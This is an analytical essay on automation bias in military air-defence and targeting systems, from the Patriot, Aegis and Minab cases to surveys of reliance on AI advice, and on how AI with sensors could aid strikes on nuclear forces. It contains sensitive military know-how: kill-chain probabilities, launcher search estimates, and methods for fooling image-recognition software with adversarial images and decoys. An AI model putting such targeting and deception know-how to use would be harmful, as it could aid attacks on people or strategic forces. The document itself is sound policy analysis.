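The captain who put off an AI update may have been prudent, or may have given up a useful defence. Crews can err through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt, or through a trust gap, which means trusting a machine less than its performance warrants. Either can get people killed, and a crew's training and habits affect which one it is prone to. The US Army and Navy offer an unusual chance to see this effect, because they have run similar air-defence systems in different ways for decades.

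### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot defends ground forces and bases, and the US Navy's Aegis defends ships. Both use radar to follow aircraft and missiles, label each radar contact (a "track") as friendly, unknown or hostile, and guide interceptors to their targets. Both rely partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares what each system can do by itself.

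| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| The crew identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | One automatic identification mode | Three functions that the crew can switch on separately or together: querying aircraft, assigning identities, and clearing false tracks from the display |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
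| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

The two systems do much the same things, but Patriot gave its crews less to adjust. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators could influence how the software conducted an engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the problem to Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s from which Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode. Safeguard was built to stop a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, whereas Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where the software is much more likely to misidentify objects.

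When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Automation made sense because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. But the Army was also very pleased with the system's performance in the war, although outside scientists disputed how well it had worked. By 2002 the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default. Over the same period, it cut its crews' training and experience, and the remaining training consisted largely of set drills.

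The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, they were to assume the contact was an enemy, so distrust of the equipment did not always lead crews to hold fire.

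### The shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. Testers already knew that Patriot could make this mistake, but the US Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

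After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby, which stopped them from firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, which guided its final approach, found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

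American Patriots engaged 11 targets in that war, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Air Force then forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in the campaign.

*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes the Army Research Laboratory's inquiry. The team found "undisciplined automation" in the design. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch the result and override it when it was wrong, which people do badly. The team also found automation bias among the crews, but was careful not to blame them too much because they had done what the Army trained and encouraged them to do.

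Hawley had made much the same criticisms in a 1992 paper, and the Army had not acted on them. His central conclusion is that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. The general who asked for the inquiry had wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do so reliably.

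The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still trained crews too briefly and moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

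Kahn and colleagues conclude more broadly that an organisation can build automation bias into its use of a tool through doctrine, training and certification. They also point out that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person approved the shot at a wrongly identified track. Requiring human approval, the usual safeguard proposed for military AI, was therefore not enough to prevent them.

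### Accidents on Aegis ships

The Navy's approach failed too, and one of its failures killed far more people. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. The official inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

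The crew went against accurate information, so over-trust in the machine does not explain the disaster, though the equipment may have contributed. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued angrily with his boss in the 1970s for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without it, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. By one reconstruction, Aegis also changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. When the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier.

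In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One jet was lost, though both crew members ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the IFF equipment and Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks. The crew wrongly believed that both were working. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared as "unknown", that the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and that the Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

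The Gettysburg case is at odds with the view that the Navy trains its crews to doubt their equipment. More than thirty years after the Navy warned trainees about faulty IFF, the cruiser's crew assumed that it worked. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people on board did not press their objections. The ship had operated apart from the carrier for nearly 60 percent of its time under way.

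The two services used similar systems but made different kinds of errors. Patriot crews followed wrong classifications, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct ones. These incidents don't show that either culture is safer, because there were only a few of them, the two services faced different threats, and nobody has published how often each system correctly held fire. The technology also differed somewhat, since Aegis crews could switch functions on one at a time.

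### Three explanations of accidents

Scholars disagree about whether better crews could have prevented such disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresees. In a tightly coupled one, one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can grow quickly, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the details, and an organisation cannot fully meet both requirements.

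The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits this theory best. Several Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track, and the standby procedure that commanders had added as a safeguard meant that an order to prepare caused the battery to fire. The theory predicts that accidents with military AI will continue however well armed forces train, and that adding software to catch errors may create new ways to fail. It gives little help in predicting how often accidents will happen.

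Researchers use the term high-reliability organisations for places with dangerous technology and very good safety records, such as aircraft carrier decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control. People there expect failure, learn from small errors, and let the most experienced person decide in an emergency, regardless of rank. Hawley thinks Patriot units fell short of this standard in 2003 and still did in 2017. On this view, services that use identical AI should have very different accident rates, depending on their crews' training and freedom to object.

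Good habits may be hard to copy, though. Hawley notes that several of these organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent service. Ding adds that in many of the operations researchers studied, safety did not have to compete with other goals, as it does in combat. Even an experienced Patriot crew would have had only about a minute to overrule the computer.

Ding, a political scientist, looks for the causes of accidents in how the software was bought and developed years earlier. The Pentagon has usually used the "waterfall" method, in which it sets requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and soldiers or sailors try it only near the end, when changes are costly. He argues that, as a result, contractors produce confusing displays and do not learn how people will really use the system, and testers find hazards too late for a redesign.

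In 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, the worst American loss of the Gulf War. The Patriot system that should have intercepted it failed because it had run for so long that a timing error had spoiled its tracking. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

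A confusing display contributed to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. Crew members using the ship's touch-screen steering lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Sailors had regularly disabled the touch screen, and the captain had grown used to running the system in a backup mode that removed some of its safeguards. This workaround made an accident more likely, although high-reliability theorists generally regard workarounds by experienced people as good for safety. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

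As a contrast, Ding examines the software that scheduled flights in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, written by Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights exceeded the program's capacity, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The US military planned and directed 2,627 flights over the whole operation.

Ding's argument adds convincingly to the older theories but is less convincing as a replacement for them. He studied three accidents and one success, all American. Patriot and Aegis were procured through the waterfall method and also worked well for decades, so that method alone is not enough to cause an accident. He grants that Kabul was a single mission, and that constant updating may be wrong for systems such as nuclear command and control.

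His theory makes the most practical prediction about military AI, which is that accidents in the 2030s will depend on whether operators are helping to design the software now. Commercial AI firms' frequent updates may help, but they could also change how a system behaves after a crew has learned its weaknesses.

### How trust changes

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how trust in a new technology tends to change over time. At first, people expect too much of it, and automation bias is most likely. Disappointment or accidents then make them trust it too little, even as it improves, which produces a trust gap. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

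His example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the Union Army.

The early period is the most dangerous for strategic stability. A military might, for example, take more risks in a crisis because it believes AI has improved its surveillance. During a trust gap, officers might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because some doubt about even a good algorithm protects against its rare errors.

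He presents this as a simplified model, and Patriot's history does not follow it. The Army was cautious when the system entered service in 1984. Success made it overconfident after 1991, and it lost much of its freedom to use the system after 2003. Laboratory research suggests a similar effect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Experience with a reliable machine may therefore make a crew less watchful, unless training keeps showing them the machine's failures.

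### Experiments on whom people believe

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing and tail.

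After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer, and in the rest they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

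The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because such people would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. As they expected, the estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those in the middle of the range and 16 percent among those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds and when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

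The differences are moderate. The experiment measured reliance in general, including sensible changes of answer after correct advice, so the 25 percent is not a rate of automation bias. The low figure at the top of the index is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran from 0 to nearly 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both questions about AI correctly.

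Members of the public may also behave differently from soldiers. To test this, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' responses with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
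|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of cases in the easier rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, allowing for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, as a share of cases in the easier rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

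Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public group. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public group. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign that military education can improve judgement about AI.

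The design cannot show that education caused the difference. The public group answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were all at an American academy and mostly men, while the public group came from nine countries and was mostly women. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public's practice score was hardly better than guessing, and someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but may not capture the whole difference.

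The last row of the table probably overstates how often people rejected good advice from the AI. The researchers call this rejection algorithm aversion and conclude that military training did not reduce it. But the number of cases they analysed (1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets) is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures probably include rounds in which the advice agreed with a person's first answer. Someone who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would then count as rejecting good advice. Since the cadets were probably right more often at the start, their true rate of rejection could be well below the public's.

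Neither experiment put people under the pressure of a real decision, and both tested individuals, whereas the crews of ships and batteries fight as teams. The experiments also measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. According to officials, an error of omission contributed to the deadliest recent accident involving military AI.

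### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed the site as military.

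Commercial satellite images show that the error was avoidable. By 2017 walls divided the school from the compound and the two had separate entrances, and by 2018 a football pitch and playground markings were visible. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

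AI was involved in the Minab school strike through Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, which is made by Palantir and draws on many intelligence sources. Bloomberg reported, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises the Bloomberg account, adds that Maven had helped to shorten staff checks from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

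If the officials are right, this was automation bias by omission, because staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. It also fits Ding's argument about software and its users, because the staff expected a check that the product did not perform. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the company later built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

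The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not released its findings. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, and the head of Central Command said that people kept the final authority over what to strike. Public reporting does not show whether Maven ranked this site as a target. It is also unclear whether slower work would have found the error, because people had reviewed the building in earlier years without correcting the main database. Political and military leaders ordered an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which would have shortened the checks with any software.

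### From a crew's error to a crisis between states

A crew's error can push two states towards war only if it harms a rival and the rival's leaders see it as deliberate or likely to happen again. The leaders must also decide that waiting would be more dangerous than responding.

Many errors do not lead to escalation because they harm the crew's own side. Air-defence crews work beneath and among their own side's aircraft, so their mistaken shots often hit friendly aircraft. The Patriots in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, and the Gettysburg hit a jet from its own carrier group. The strike on Minab harmed an adversary, but the United States had already chosen to go to war with Iran.

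Whether an accident leads to escalation depends on the rival's situation as well as on the error. The American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner during a battle with Iranian boats, killing 290 people, and the disaster has damaged relations between the two countries ever since. Yet Iran did not go to war with the United States, and two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran was exhausted and much the weaker side, and had little to gain from a larger fight.

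Leaders also usually have time to ask what happened, and strong reasons not to go to war over an accident. Ding cites a 1995 article in which the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. But that record comes from crises in which people had hours or days to think, whereas the F-16 pilot over Iraq had seconds. When his own side's radar locked on to him, he concluded that an enemy was about to fire and fired first. This is the situation of Schelling's burglar, except that the two sides were allies and the first alarming signal came from a machine.

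Errors are therefore more dangerous when a rival's leaders are in a position more like the pilot's than like that of Iran's leaders in 1988. Their position would be more like the pilot's if one side's automated system reacted to the other's before any officer could intervene, or if the error damaged radars or command posts that the rival needs for its nuclear forces. Ding considers an accident at sea one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China, whose ships often operate near each other.

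Horowitz suggests that states could prepare for such accidents with an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the new agreement, states would share information about military systems that use machine learning. A government could then explain an accident more quickly and credibly.

To reassure a rival, a government would first have to learn the truth from its own forces. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch in the carrier group gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report. The pilot shared an account of the shootdown with squadron mates, and a third party later posted it on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody was acting to prevent a repeat. The truth could take longer to reach a leader whose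 officers fear punishment for reporting bad news, as many Chinese officers now do.

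## AI combined with sensors and precision weapons against nuclear forces

No single weapon system can destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal. Software that recognises a missile launcher in a satellite image does no damage by itself, and an accurate missile is useless against a launcher the attacker cannot locate. Two weapons interact when together they have an effect that neither has alone. Most of what AI could add to a counterforce attack would come from such interactions, so it depends heavily on what else the attacker has.

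### Find, track and strike

To destroy a hidden target, an attacker must find it, track it until a weapon arrives, and hit it. The chance of success is the three chances multiplied together, as long as a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely. The figures below are assumptions that show how the multiplication works.

| Find | Track | Strike | Chance that the attack succeeds |
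|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Raising the probability of success at any one step from 0.5 to 0.9, while the other two stay at 0.5, adds 10 percentage points to the probability that all three succeed. Three such gains would total 30 points, but improving all three steps together adds about 60, and the extra 30 come from the interaction between the improvements.

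The same software therefore helps some states more than others. Better finding adds 10 percentage points to the whole chain's chance of success for a state that is poor at tracking and striking, and 32 points for a state that already succeeds at each 90 percent of the time. Armed services often underfund some links, and a weak link limits the whole chain. If the strike succeeds only half the time, better AI in the other links cannot raise the overall chance of success above 50 percent.

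AI can help with several steps in an attack, for example by recognising a launcher, predicting where it will go and steering the weapon. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Journal of Strategic Studies*) examines how small satellites, hypersonic weapons, machine learning, cyberattacks and quantum technologies might affect nuclear forces over the next 10 to 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran consider machine learning most dangerous in combination with the other technologies. Satellites could watch a country continuously while drones with their own sensors searched for launchers, and a cyberattack on air defences could let the drones in. In 2007, Israel reportedly used a cyberattack to blind Syrian air-defence operators, and it bombed an unfinished reactor without losing any aircraft.

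### Hunting a mobile launcher

A launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within about 8 kilometres of its last known position after 10 minutes, an area of roughly 220 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the radius is 25 kilometres and the area is about 1,960 square kilometres, so tripling the delay makes the area nine times as large.

The delay is mainly the time needed to process a sighting and order a strike, plus the weapon's flight time. If processing takes 10 minutes, the flight takes 20, and one warhead destroys any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres, a warhead aimed at random within the circle has about a 2.5 percent chance of success. Software that cuts processing to one minute would alone raise this to about 5 percent, and a missile that halves the flight time would alone raise it to about 6 percent. Together they would raise it to about 19 percent.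 Real launchers keep mostly to roads, which helps the attacker, but they also shelter under bridges and in tunnels.

Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so an attacker might have to cover the whole area a mobile launcher could reach in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several warheads, and up to a dozen, for each launcher confined to a single road. If the launcher can choose among roads or drive off them after a warning, it would take at least several dozen. Attacking 100 such launchers would take thousands.

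Hypersonic glide vehicles, which leave their rocket early and glide through the atmosphere, travel 6,000 kilometres in 19 minutes, only 6 minutes less than a warhead on the usual ballistic path. Older missiles on a flatter path arrive 2 to 4 minutes sooner than glide vehicles. The advantage of glide vehicles is that they can change course towards a target that has moved, but someone has to send them its new position. The United States has chosen not to send its nuclear missiles new instructions in flight, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the link and even divert a warhead.

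Tracking is also harder than daily satellite photographs suggest, because cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have for about 30 percent of all hours over land. Weather records for 2021 show that two American submarine bases and two bomber bases were all visible at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but covering a whole country takes many satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that watching an area 75 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across, would take 88 radar satellites at about $1 billion each. A Finnish company, ICEYE, now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. Each surveys about a hundredth of the area a large one would have covered. Matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion, so the saving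 is much smaller than the price of one small satellite suggests. The larger number of satellites would, however, pass overhead more often.

Analysts or software must then pick the launchers out of the images. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software that mistakes other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could still produce about 100 false targets for each real one. That implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. If spies or intercepted radio signals narrowed the search to places with 10,000 other vehicles per launcher, the same software would produce one false target for each real one. Better intelligence can thus cut false targets a hundredfold without any change to the AI.

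### Why most of the launchers is not enough

An attacker that finds and destroys most of a nuclear force still faces retaliation from the rest. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 0.9 chance of finding and destroying each one. On average 10 launchers survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. If the chance for each launcher rises to 0.99, one survives on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent.

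These figures assume that each launcher is destroyed or survives independently of the others, which is unlikely if one program has to recognise all of them. Suppose the software finds every launcher 98 times out of 100, and in the other two cases an unfamiliar disguise hides half of them. Each launcher still has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed, and one still survives on average. But the chance of destroying them all is now 98 percent, and in the remaining 2 percent of cases about 50 launchers can still fire.

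A shared flaw therefore makes a perfect strike more likely, but it also makes a failed strike much worse. A leader could not tell from the average success rate in peacetime tests which outcome to expect. That average would be even more misleading if the tests had left out the disguise that mattered.

Using software from two suppliers might not solve the problem. Computer scientists can alter an image so slightly that people notice nothing but a program mislabels it, and an image altered to fool one program often fools others that different teams built. They can also produce such images without knowing a program's internal workings, by training a substitute on the same task. Researchers defeated 13 proposed defences in a 2020 paper. Much of this research uses digital images, although some researchers have altered physical objects such as stop signs. Hiding a real launcher from both cameras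 and radar is harder than fooling one program.

Software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. In an experiment the press reported in 2021, the US Air Force trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen almost from above. It was right 25 percent of the time but indicated a success rate of 90 percent. Newer models would probably do better on that test, but testers can include only the conditions they have thought of. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the Patriot system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before it could cope, and a nuclear attack would leave no time for such corrections.

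### Submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest part of an arsenal to find because seawater blocks radar and most other signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI might make these submarines easier to find by combining faint signs from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and satellite radar used to look for waves on the surface. Underwater drones could then investigate each possible contact.

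Physical limits make submarines hard to detect, even with AI. Fetter and Sankaran note that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. Its magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so conventional magnetic sensors detect a well-protected submarine only within a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors might extend this to a few kilometres, if engineers can separate the signal from natural changes in the Earth's field. Because the field weakens so quickly, AI that could recognise a signal eight times fainter would only double the detection range.

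American missile submarines can hide in almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A drone with a sensor range of 5 kilometres, flying at 120 kilometres an hour, can search about 29,000 square kilometres a day. Searching the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, comparable to the number of airliners in flight at any moment. Underwater drones move about a tenth as fast, so the same search would take about 100,000.

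Submarines are much easier to find where they must pass through a narrow strait. Soviet submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and the US Navy became good at tracking them there. Chinese submarines face a similar problem, for example in the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. Better sensors at such chokepoints would threaten China's submarines much more than America's, which sail directly into open ocean.

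An attacker that finds a submarine in a strait may still be unable to follow it for weeks. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered underwater drone would have the speed and endurance to do so. Winter-Levy adds that an attacker would need to destroy every submarine at about the same time, since one that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. He cites a study by the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

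### The counterforce debate

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is eroding the protection nuclear forces once had. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, explains that states protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017.

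An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 now. Two warheads per silo would now leave about 2, if failures are independent. Better guidance and navigation explain the improvement since 1985, and AI contributed little. AI matters more against concealed forces. Lieber and Press are more cautious about these, writing that finding mobile forces remains a major challenge but is becoming easier as satellites, drones and data processing improve together.

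*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) sets out the assumptions behind the argument that mobile launchers are vulnerable. Satellites are assumed to pass over the roads every 24 minutes, while drones and other aircraft fill the gaps. Satellites alone would not be enough, because a launcher can drive 20 kilometres between passes and could then be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. The argument therefore depends on drones that can operate near or over an enemy's territory, which air defences would try to prevent.

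Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) begins with a similar concern, that better sensors and data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines. But it considers negotiations to keep retaliatory forces viable, as well as stronger deterrence and defences.

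In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press's response is printed with it. The objection is strong against a general claim about nuclear deterrence, because surviving submarines are enough to retaliate. It has less force against the narrower claim, which Lieber and Press also make, that weaker nuclear states are losing their protection.

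China is the most important test of the narrower claim. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* uses a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate what would survive an American first strike. None of China's present silos would be expected to survive. China may have loaded many more silos by 2035, but only two or three of their missiles would be expected to survive. If China's mobile launchers were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The results depend on assumptions about accuracy, silo strength and the chance of detecting a launcher, none of which outsiders can check.

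Thirty surviving warheads could still destroy American cities, but they are few enough that supporters of missile defence hope to intercept them. A defence that could stop 20 warheads would hardly matter against 500, but it would matter a great deal against the 30 left after a first strike. China therefore has reason to judge American tracking software and interceptors together, even though different agencies build them for different purposes.

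CSIS nevertheless thinks a disarming strike on China would remain very difficult. The United States would have to keep about half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia. Its conventional cruise missiles cannot reach the silos deep inside China, and it could not count on controlling the air above them.

Attempts to hunt mobile missile launchers have had mixed results. American-led forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's in 1991. In June 2025, Israel said it had destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, about a third of the force, and Iran's salvos shrank from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in later ones. CSIS credits this to years of infiltration, drones smuggled into Iran and precision weapons. Shrinking the salvos this much was valuable when the missiles were conventional. But if Israel's figures are right, about 240 launchers survived, and the same result against a nuclear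 state would be catastrophic for the attacker.

Most sceptics assume that a threatened state will have time to respond. Lalwani accepts that a sudden, very rapid advance in AI could change the calculation. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) puts more weight on this danger, though it says a successful disarming strike has so far been nearly impossible. Fetter and Sankaran were probably too pessimistic about the pace of AI, since they relied partly on a 2020 study that called continued progress in deep learning unsustainable. Faster progress does not weaken their points about the ocean or flight times, because those depend on physics.

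### Hiding with the same technologies

A state that fears losing its launchers can disguise them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile nuclear missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Analysts could not have told it in satellite images from the hundreds of thousands of real ones on Soviet roads.

Decoys similarly force an attacker to spread its weapons over more targets. If 100 launchers move among 900 convincing copies, an attacker who can hit 100 objects will on average destroy 10 real launchers. Generative AI could also produce radio traffic that resembles a real unit's. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of false transmitters for each real one. At sea, loudspeakers could play recordings of a submarine, and cheap devices could imitate or drown out its hull's magnetic field.

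The analyst Edward Geist argues that AI could become a "fog of war machine" that helps deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. If so, better AI on both sides could make retaliation more secure. The defender can also keep its best disguises out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker cannot train its software on them.

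The attacker can counter decoys by combining data from different kinds of sensor. A false lorry may look right in a photograph but give off no engine heat, and a false transmitter may send messages from a place where no vehicle stands. A decoy then has to fool every sensor at once, which makes it more expensive. Deception is therefore most useful to a state that knows roughly which sensors its rival has and can afford to fool all of them. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that North Korea or Iran might get help with this from Russia or China.

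Moving launchers out of their bases protects them but can alarm a rival. Even if satellites cannot follow launchers on the road, they may detect the preparations for leaving a base. A rival that expected war might then see a last chance to strike before the launchers scattered. A state that expected this would want to scatter its launchers earlier in a crisis, which the rival could mistake for preparation to attack.

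Some uses of the same technology don't have this drawback. Hundreds or thousands of small communications satellites are much harder to destroy than a few large ones, so they can help orders reach surviving nuclear forces. A state that is sure its orders will get through has less reason to launch its weapons quickly.

The United States also has launchers to hide, because the US Army and Marine Corps have placed mobile units with conventional missiles in the Pacific. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) treats these units' survival against Chinese forces as an open question and proposes countering Chinese surveillance as a possible way to protect them.

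### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

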